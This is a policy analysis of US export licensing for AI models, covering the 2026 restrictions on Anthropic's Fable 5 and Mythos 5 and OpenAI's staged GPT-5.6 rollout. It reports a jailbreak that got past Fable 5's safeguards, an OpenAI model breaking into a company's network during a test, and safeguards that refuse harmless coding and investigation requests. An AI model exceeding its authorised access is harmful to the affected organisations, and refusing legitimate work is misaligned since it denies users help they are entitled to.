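# The competitive costs of US export licensing for AI models

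## How US export licensing applies to AI

Export licensing requires firms to get government permission before they send certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. The United States has long applied it to dual-use products, which have both civilian and military uses, such as encryption software, satellites and computer chips. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied it to finished AI models, ordering the developer Anthropic to get licences before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law in dispute dates from 2018, before these models existed. Critics say such orders push users toward foreign developers and make the country lose its influence over how AI is governed, while defenders say some models are dangerous enough to justify a delay.

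### The Act, the regulations and the agency

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, part of the U.S. Code's title on *War and National Defense* (2021), lets the president control the export of "items", which can be commodities, software or technology. Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use something, whether or not it is written down. The Act also covers re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country that change who uses an item or what it is used for. A server sold lawfully to a firm in Malaysia therefore stays subject to US export controls if the firm later sells it to another company there.

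The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the licensing system under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR include a list of controlled items, each with a classification number that determines which destinations need a licence. The rules also apply well beyond the US border. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* lists four ways an item can fall under them: it originated in the United States, it was exported from there, it was made abroad with more than a minimal share of American content, or it is the "direct product" of American technology or equipment. The last category lets Washington regulate a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes for a non-American customer.

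To get an export licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which decides with the participation of other departments, such as Defense, State and Energy. BIS may attach conditions to a licence and can later suspend or revoke it. Much depends on the review policy attached to each licence requirement. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS denies the application unless the applicant can overcome the presumption, while under "case-by-case" review it starts with no presumption either way. Congress barred BIS from charging fees and required it to give applicants its reasons for a denial. Congress also said, in a non-binding statement, that BIS should generally decide within 30 days.

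### Deemed exports and is-informed letters

The Act counts the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, usually called a deemed export. A foreign person is anyone who is not a citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a member of certain protected groups. For example, an engineer on a work visa who opens a controlled file in a California office has received an export. A training slide deck from SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, lists the ordinary ways deemed exports happen: phone calls, e-mail, conference talks, factory tours that give a good look at the equipment, and computer access.

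The deemed-export rule matters to AI companies because their staff may include foreign nationals. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official who worked on AI and chip policy, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration generally exempted its emerging-technology controls from the rule because it was concerned about the effect on domestic business. The Act does not require later administrations to do the same.

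Exporters normally learn what needs a licence from the published list. The Act also allows BIS to tell a person "individually by specific notice" that a licence is now required, which it does through an is-informed letter. The letter binds the company that receives it, and BIS need not publish it. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* describes how BIS used such a letter in April 2025 to require licences for Nvidia's sales of its H20 chip to China. The only public record was Nvidia's own securities filing. The government issued no public document when it reversed the decision that July.

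There are decent reasons to allow export restrictions by private letter. Drafting a rule takes time, and publishing it gives the buyers it targets time to stock up before it takes effect. If the concern is a flaw in a particular product, a public explanation might also draw attention to the flaw. But other companies cannot read the letter to work out whether their own products will be restricted next.

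### Chips, weights and access

The government can try to control AI at three points: the chips that train and run models, the model weights, and access to a model that stays on its developer's servers.

Chips are the easiest part of AI to control because they are physical goods that have to be shipped, and few companies can make the best ones. Until November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), exporters needed licences to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, and to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries, wherever those companies took delivery. The control still had gaps, mostly involving service contracts. Chinese firms could not lawfully buy the chips, but it appeared they could rent time on them in data centers in Malaysia or Singapore, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

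Weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are harder to control. Anyone who has them can run the model, and they are stored as a file that can be copied without removing the original and sent abroad without passing through customs. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, these would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive.

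How hard it is to control the export of a model depends on whether its weights are open or closed. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access through its own service, so the government has one company to regulate and there is one set of servers to guard against theft. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A licence requirement can do almost nothing after that, because copies are already in many countries and can't be recalled. In 2024 the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, recommended that the government monitor open models and keep the ability to restrict future ones if the risks came to outweigh the benefits.

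Access is the hardest of the three to fit into the law. When a customer in Paris sends a question to a model in Virginia and gets an answer back, no chips or weights move. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was outside the EAR, because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and adds that BIS had lobbied for a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it power over remote use. The bill has not become law, but in November 2026 BIS introduced licence rules for data centers that rent chips to Chinese companies. WilmerHale doubts that the 2018 Act authorizes all of these rules.

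That advice concerned rented computers. A hosted model is slightly different, because its answer might itself contain controlled technology, which would make sending it an export in the ordinary sense. Another possible legal basis is the president's power under the Act to control what Americans do, as well as what they ship, where the activity relates to a short list of dangers that includes missiles, chemical and biological weapons and foreign military intelligence services. The June letter reportedly relied on the EAR's military-intelligence controls, which would fit that basis. McGuire, who had not seen the letter, thought there were probably ways to regulate access through a developer's programming interface but found it unclear how the pieces fitted together.

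Developers also have trouble telling which customers are foreign, because the e-mail address and payment card they usually have for a user don't show citizenship. If the deemed-export rule applies, blocking foreign internet addresses is not enough, because a French student in Boston is also a foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign from domestic users and so disabled the models for everyone.

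Hosted access is in one respect easier to control than chips or model weights. A government can end it everywhere in an afternoon by instructing one company, whereas smuggled chips keep working and leaked weights cannot be recalled. The difficulties are finding clear legal authority and cutting off only the intended users.

### The rise and removal of the control on closed weights

The United States once wrote a general export rule for model weights, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, in its last days. Most of the rule dealt with chips, but it also created classification 4E091 on the control list for the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*, this was the first export control on model weights.

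A model came under 4E091 if it was trained with at least 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion arithmetic steps), including any later fine-tuning. The entry covered only the model's weights, not its architecture or surrounding code. BIS said at the time that it did not believe any existing model met this threshold, but it expected the best models to do so soon.

Exceptions took out a large part of the field:

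- Published weights were exempt, however much computation had gone into them. Most open-weight models qualified, depending on their licence terms.
- A closed model built on top of a published one was exempt if the extra training stayed within 10^25 operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher. For a published model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, 10% would be only 5 × 10^24, so the fixed allowance of 10^25 applied.
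- A closed model was exempt if it had used less training computation than the most powerful published model.

The last exception allowed the threshold to rise. If anyone had released an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with fewer operations would no longer have been controlled. In effect, BIS conceded that there is little point in licensing a model when a stronger one is free to download. But training operations are a crude measure of a model's ability, since a well-made model can outperform one trained with more computation.

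For weights that remained covered, exporters needed a licence for every destination, and BIS would presume denial outside a short list of allied countries. Some deemed exports to employees were exempt. A companion provision extended American jurisdiction to weights trained abroad on certain chips or servers subject to the EAR.

The AI Diffusion Rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. Both objections concern competitive costs, and they came from the same department that wrote to Anthropic thirteen months later.

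BIS told its staff not to enforce the rule, but 4E091 stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another year and a half. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that the non-enforcement announcement was a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The United States still had a written worldwide control on closed weights when the June letter went out, but it chose not to apply that control and acted by private notice instead.

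BIS formally removed the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the same rule that set the new data center requirements. BIS notes that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". The document uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier ones used "artificial intelligence", because a presidential order changed the official term. The new rule deleted 4E091 and the provision on weights trained abroad, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms.

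Since that date, no entry on the control list has applied to model weights as such. Developers have no published threshold for checking whether their next model will need a licence. BIS can still act by letter, and according to WilmerHale, the November rule added another provision for individual notices. McGuire objects to this approach, arguing that companies need a framework that sets out in advance what they may do. He concedes that the Biden administration's controls also kept changing and that businesses called them unpredictable.

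### What Congress required on competitiveness

Congress addressed the competitive cost of controls in the Act's opening statement of policy. Under its first paragraph, the United States is to use export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only as far as necessary. Another paragraph states that national security requires American leadership in science and technology, and that this leadership depends on American firms being competitive in world markets. It adds that the effect of controls on that leadership must be "evaluated on an ongoing basis" and taken into account when imposing them. Congress also wrote that controls imposed by one country alone on items "widely available from foreign sources" are generally less effective, and it ordered Commerce to set up a process for judging whether a comparable foreign product exists in sufficient quantity to make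 a control ineffective.

The same statement also lists security purposes for controls, including stopping terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction, preserving American military superiority, and preventing deliberate disruption of critical infrastructure. That last purpose is directly relevant to AI models that can find and exploit flaws in software. The Act lets officials use its powers only to further all these objectives together, so they cannot rely on either half of the statement alone.

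Section 1758 of the 2018 law that contains the Act sets up a standing process among government departments to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. Those running it must consider the development of these technologies abroad, the effect that export controls may have on their development in the United States, and whether the controls limit their spread to other countries. The process must include a period for public comment. Within BIS, the Emerging Technology Division does the analysis, which covers American technology leadership and foreign availability.

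These provisions have less force than their wording suggests. The section 1758 factors govern which technologies to control under that section, but the section also allows interim controls, such as "informing a person that a license is required for export". A letter that rests on another part of the Act, as the June one reportedly did, need not go through that process. The general policy on competitiveness still applies to such a letter, but the paragraph that calls for continuing evaluation does not name who must do it or require anyone to publish the result. Commerce published nothing about the June letter in the Federal Register, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone made the evaluation before the letter went out.

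## The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models in June and July 2026

On 2 June 2026, ten days before Commerce wrote to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which expressly excludes any compulsory licence or preclearance for new AI models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. The order instead invites developers to let the government examine a powerful new model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* attributes the cut to a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions.

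The order applies to "covered frontier models" but does not define them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the National Security Agency and several other bodies had until 1 August to set up the voluntary review and devise a classified test of cyber capabilities that would determine which models qualified. So in June, officials worried about a model had no agreed threshold for danger or standard procedure to follow.

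### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much heavier safeguards. These include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the public but gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. It considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept the public from using this ability through Fable 5, so officials had reason to worry about jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around safeguards.

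Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found such a technique. According to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and about 24 hours of scrambling followed.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main sentence, which required Anthropic, until further notice, to apply for an individual licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", including deemed exports. Reuters saw a copy and reported, in a story the Miami Herald carried,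 that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Both accounts can be true, since Lutnick could name the feared users without describing the flaw.

Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night, although Lutnick had not ordered it to cut off Americans. The requirement took effect at once, and the company could not sort its users by nationality in time. Its other models stayed available. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that customers can hide their location with a VPN, and that an American could lawfully query the model and forward the answers to a foreigner. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions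 Remain* (2026) adds that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic. With a week's notice, the company could perhaps have kept the models running for customers whose staff it could verify.

The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) observed that this might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

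### The dispute over the danger

Rozenshtein summarizes the government's side as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

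Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow. On 12 June it wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. On 30 June, after two weeks of reviewing Amazon's report with officials, it added that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to produce one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce it, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

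If those tests are right, the results in Amazon's report were a poor reason to single out Fable 5. The tests are less informative about the jailbreak itself, because the main worry about a jailbreak is what else it might unlock. Anthropic says this one exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but Anthropic ran the tests and wanted its product back on sale. The government's evidence is even harder to assess. In late July, Rasser wrote that it was still unclear what the technical claims were and whether any third party had validated them. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department, examined Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

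The two sides also disagreed about what standard to apply. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. But it objected that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so a consistent policy of withdrawing models over a single narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. This argument is weaker for Fable 5 than for most models. A jailbreak matters more when the underlying model is more dangerous, and by Anthropic's account Fable 5 was the most dangerous model available.

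Politics made the government's motives harder to judge. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June letter, and the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar export controls to other companies' comparable models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* records speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic. Two weeks later, officials also held back an OpenAI model, which made targeting less likely to be the full explanation, though they did so by request, while Anthropic had received an order.

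### How access returned

More than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director asking them to lift the ban. They argued that it had taken the best models away from the people who defend computer systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

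On 26 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which said he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. According to the terms Reddie quotes, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the entities listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Commerce therefore did not need to rule on a licence application for each listed customer. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* noted that the letter did not mention Fable 5, the model most people had been using.

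According to Anthropic's notice, Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day, 1 July. Rasser dates the return of public access a day too early, to 30 June.

The export control on Mythos 5 also ended on 30 June, but Anthropic had restored access only for a set of US organizations that the government approved on 26 June, and was still coordinating with officials on access for its other partners at home and abroad. A July update to the notice announces that access to both models "is now restored", but for Mythos 5 that could not have meant access for the general public. In late July, National Law Review still described access to Mythos 5 as limited to approved US institutions. Foreign partners in Project Glasswing were therefore still waiting for access weeks after the control ended.

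In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers the requests that the classifier blocks. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, faster reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing.

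With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a shared scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The current proposal scores four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily others could discover it

Amazon's finding would score low on the first of these if Anthropic's tests are right. Anthropic has in effect built its argument from June into the scale it proposes, though a government might reasonably want to know the same thing.

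### OpenAI's delayed launch

On the same day as Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released its three GPT-5.6 models, the largest of which is called Sol, to a small group of customers. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, OpenAI had been previewing the models to the government for about a month. The company expected that it might have to stagger the launch, but not that the government would approve each customer or that the initial group would be only about 20 companies.

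Accounts of the government's role in choosing those customers vary. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a limited preview, held at the government's request, for partners whose participation the company had "shared with the government". Axios reported that the government approved the participants. OpenAI says it sends names and the government gives feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

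OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it, writing that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It said it had agreed because this looked like the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. It also judged that Sol was below the "critical" level of cyber risk in its own safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI conceded that such thresholds cannot capture every way someone might use a model or combine it with other tools, which is a fair reason for some caution even with models below them.

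CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that all three models would launch publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the limited preview began. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* reported this as a green light from the administration. A White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that the companies alone decide on timing and scope, and that any testing is voluntary.

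The White House position is legally correct. The June executive order excludes mandatory preclearance, and reports of the OpenAI episode describe requests and meetings but no legal order. But OpenAI received the request two weeks after Commerce used a private letter to take a competitor's best models off the market, and the company probably took that into account. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, describes the result as an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls the government's approach "a backdoor licensing regime".

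A binding export requirement forced Anthropic to withdraw a model that customers were already using, while OpenAI delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Strictly, only the Anthropic restriction was export licensing. The GPT-5.6 delay should be counted as a cost of the government's wider effort to control access, not of export law.

Withdrawing a model disrupts people who have already changed their work to use it. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, uses Anthropic's models and has developers in Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes a court filing in which Legion said it "instantaneously" lost the tool at the center of its development. Legion called the harm "existential", which is difficult to accept because the model had been out for three days and Anthropic's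 older models still worked. A delay causes less immediate disruption because customers keep the tools they already had. They still lose the work they could have done with the better model, but nobody sues over that loss.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lawyers disagree about whether Commerce had the power to issue the June letter, because a hosted model stays on American servers while foreigners use it. Rozenshtein separates three things Commerce might claim to control: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model.

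Model weights fit export law best, but ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Export controls could also plausibly cover the model's answers, since detailed help with a cyberattack tool might count as controlled technology. To justify blocking all foreign access because of those answers, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to prevent them. The legal question would then depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

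Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter difficult to defend even on the answers theory, because Commerce imposed the requirement on the models without mentioning particular answers or the controlled items they might help produce. The problem with the access theory is that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology does not count, since it reveals nothing. Users of Fable 5 see its answers but not its weights, architecture or code. BIS took a similar view of software as a service in a 2014 opinion, which Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which Rozenshtein reads as a sign that members thought existing law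 did not cover remote use.

Commerce's best reply is that foreign developers may be able to copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. If so, access starts to look like a transfer of the technology. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, have distilled its models. Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the EAR do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

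The analogy is good, but it only covers foreigners inside the country, since sending object code abroad can still be an export. For users abroad, the better argument against Commerce is that Anthropic sends them no software.

The letter restricted every foreigner, although the military-intelligence control that Commerce relied on applies to users from a defined set of countries including China, Russia and Venezuela. A defender could say that a narrower rule would fail because users can disguise their location. Commerce also cited its power under section 1758 to place interim controls on emerging technologies. According to Just Security, is-informed letters are common in the chip trade, where they usually concern particular customers, but the breadth of this one is unprecedented.

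Anthropic had another possible defense, since the EAR exempt software that its owner has already disseminated widely, but this is hard to reconcile with the claim that users never receive the software. The unenforced control on closed weights would not have helped Commerce much either, because the weights were not leaving Anthropic's servers.

Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 1758, and what facts supported its finding about military intelligence. They also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether officials had tested all models against the same standard. They wanted to know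 what criteria would end the restriction and whether anyone had asked Anthropic to fix the problem first, the point on which Sacks's account depends. The members requested a reply by 26 June, the day Lutnick sent the exemption letter.

Legion sued on 23 June, asking a federal judge in Washington to set the order aside. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that Legion also planned to seek a preliminary order against enforcement. Legion argued, among other things, that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which a separate sanctions law protects from presidential control. Anthropic did not join the suit, and thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter.

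Legion dropped its claims within days of the controls ending (Sawicki, 7 July 2026: *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), so the court never ruled on whether foreign access to a hosted model is an export. If Commerce sends another such letter, the company that receives it will face the same uncertainty. It will probably comply first, as Anthropic did, because a court is unlikely to answer the question before the model has to go offline.

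## The argument that licensing helps foreign developers

Critics of the June restrictions often argued that blocking an American model does not stop foreigners from using AI, because they can turn to a foreign developer instead. Trade groups had made much the same argument about chips since late 2024. The most ambitious version concludes that licensing costs the United States influence over how AI is governed, and it needs five premises:

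1. Licensing delays releases or makes access unpredictable.
2. Foreign developers can supply a close enough substitute in that time.
3. Users move to the substitute and stay with it.
4. Those foreign developers work under weaker safety, security and transparency rules.
5. Their gain reduces US influence over how AI is governed.

### What follows if a premise is false

| False premise | What is left of the argument |
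|---|---|
| 1. Delay or unpredictability | Nothing. Foreign developers may still win users, but licensing is not the reason. |
| 2. Close substitute | Users lose the work they could have done with the withheld model, and its developer loses sales. Foreign developers gain little. |
| 3. Users move and stay | Foreign developers gain some temporary business at most. |
| 4. Weaker rules | American firms lose customers and the United States may lose influence, but the customers are no less safe. |
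| 5. Lost influence | American firms lose customers, who end up with models made under weaker rules, but US influence survives. |

Either of premises 4 and 5 could be true without the other. If customers moved to European developers, for example, the United States could lose influence to governments with stricter rules than its own. Customers could also move to less careful developers while the United States kept its influence by other means, such as its hold over advanced chips.

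Premise 1 combines two complaints, delayed releases and sudden withdrawals, that call for different remedies. A delay ends when the model comes out, but customers may worry about sudden withdrawals long after access returns. A faster review would shorten the delay but would not reassure customers who fear another withdrawal. Published criteria and deadlines would make access more predictable, even if every model still had to wait a month.

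Premise 2 concerns foreign substitutes, but the closest substitute may be American. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, its customers could still use its older models or OpenAI's. Some of the business Anthropic lost could therefore have gone to OpenAI, another American company.

The argument also assumes that licensing is what causes users to switch to Chinese models. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubts that it is the main cause. He told Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, that companies choose Chinese models mostly because they are cheap and because engineers can download the weights and adapt them, though he agrees that erratic policy makes the problem worse. If he is right, most users of Chinese models would have chosen them anyway, and only the rest count as displacement.

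The argument depends on five premises, so it is easier to doubt than any one of them. If each premise is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is about 33% (0.8⁵). The premises are also matters of degree, so all five could be true and the total effect still small. Even a large effect would not prove that licensing is a mistake, since a delay might prevent something worse.

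### Who makes the argument

None of the best-known statements of the argument includes all five premises. Most end with lost markets or lost "leadership" and leave out how either relates to AI governance.

Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly come closest to making this argument in a letter of 3 August 2026, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). They argue that developers, customers and allies who cannot predict access to American models "will plan around that uncertainty". Developers may postpone releases, customers may keep American models out of critical work, and companies and governments may adopt Chinese models as a hedge. The senators warn that this would weaken American technological leadership and expose users to censorship, espionage and theft of intellectual property. Their concern is with Chinese systems in particular,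 which is narrower than a concern about weak rules in general.

The letter offers two pieces of weak evidence. After the June suspension, the share price of a Chinese AI lab under US export restrictions roughly doubled, but this reflects investors' expectations, which may differ from what users did. The senators also cite a company whose network OpenAI's models broke into during a test that went wrong in July. The company had to investigate with a Chinese model because an American one kept refusing to help. The refusals came from the developer's own safeguards, so the case is relevant to licensing only if government pressure made those safeguards stricter. The senators suggest that it might, and the classifier Anthropic added to get Fable 5 back on sale does refuse more harmless coding requests.

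The senators belong to the opposition party, but they do not oppose export controls. Axios (2025) reported that Warner and Coons had signed an earlier letter defending restrictions on chip sales to China and criticizing the administration's support for American open-weight models. In 2026 they and their colleagues asked for a framework in law, with public standards and a way for companies to appeal. They also asked officials to assess whether the June actions could encourage the adoption of Chinese models, without saying that they would. Gillibrand is less cautious in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026), saying that current policy is "pushing the world to Chinese alternatives".

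The security experts who wrote to Commerce in June were concerned instead that defenders would lose their tools while attackers kept theirs. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized their open letter, and SC Media counted 126 signatures, including those of at least 21 chief executives. They wrote that Chinese models are "only months behind the best American models" and that China's government probably has better ones in private (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*). Defenders could lose their tools even if no customer switched to a Chinese model, so the letter depends on only the first two premises.

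Like Anthropic, the signers said that other models could do what had alarmed the government. If so, defenders could have used those models too, and the suspension hurt them less. Zack Korman, a co-founder of the security startup Embroidery, complained that the letter's statements "contradict each other" and said most defenders had no access to Mythos anyway. The statements are compatible if Fable 5 was better at security work overall but Amazon had demonstrated a capability that other models shared. Stamos gave roughly that account in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). He said the alarm was over proofs of concept, which are demonstrations that a flaw can be exploited, and that only the Mythos models could turn these into fully autonomous attacks. Many signers depend on such tools for their work or run companies that sell security products, which gives them a stake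 in access as well as more relevant expertise than most people in the dispute.

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) makes the commercial case most directly. Stratfor, the geopolitical analysis arm of the risk firm RANE, warned on 30 June that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals develop competing models and sell them abroad. Stratfor sells forecasts to businesses and has no obvious stake in either side. OpenAI objected to its own staged release but did not predict that users would turn to a Chinese competitor.

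### The industry letters on chips

Companies had used the argument against the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could import. Five technology trade groups, including the Software & Information Industry Association, warned that the limits would hand foreign markets to US adversaries and speed up the development of rival technology (SIIA, *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework*, 2024). The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) added that customers would "design out" American parts and see the United States as an unreliable supplier. It also noted that the rule gave India and Luxembourg the same allowance.

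Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* emphasized that countries in the rule's second tier, including Poland, Israel and India, lacked confidence that they could buy enough computing power in future. Microsoft expected these countries to turn to China. It wanted to remove only the rule's caps and keep its security standards for data centers.

The companies had a clear commercial interest. Chip makers wanted to sell more chips, and Microsoft had just announced a $700 million expansion of its data centers in Poland. Their position on controls also depended on whose sales were at risk. TechNet, an association of technology executives, warned in its *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) that middle-tier countries would find other suppliers. But it also suggested limiting China's AI with measures like the first Trump administration's sanctions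 on Huawei, which it credited with halting China's rise in telecommunications. A cap on American exports would reduce its members' sales, whereas sanctions on a Chinese competitor might increase them.

Politicians in both parties have adopted the argument. Alford (2025), a Republican congressman, wrote to Lutnick that the Diffusion Rule "would have helped China win the AI race".

Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) took the opposite view. It strongly supported the rule and recommended export restrictions on some model weights, fourteen months before Commerce restricted Anthropic's own models. It argued that Chinese chips were so inferior that foreign buyers would have to invest in American infrastructure and accept American conditions, and that strict controls would increase American influence by letting the United States set the standards for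 AI. Anthropic also had an interest in the rule, because American labs were short of chips and limits on foreign sales might have left more for them.

The two camps made opposite predictions about the same rule because they disagreed about premise 2, which is easier to satisfy for models than for chips. A foreign chip maker has to manufacture enough chips to replace the American ones, while a foreign developer can release an open-weight model once and let everyone copy it. Users still need chips to run the model, but not necessarily the newest ones.

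### What displacement leaves out

Displacement means that users, revenue or development move to foreign firms because of an export control. Writers on both sides often cite evidence that does not show displacement.

Diversion occurs when a forbidden buyer gets a controlled product through smugglers or front companies. Anthropic's comment cites a $390 million scheme, alleged by Singaporean prosecutors, to pass servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. Nvidia still makes the sale in such cases, and the buyer goes to the trouble because local chips are not good enough. Heavy smuggling therefore suggests that displacement is weak, at least for that product. Stricter licensing in third countries may reduce smuggling, but it also gives honest buyers there more reason to look elsewhere.

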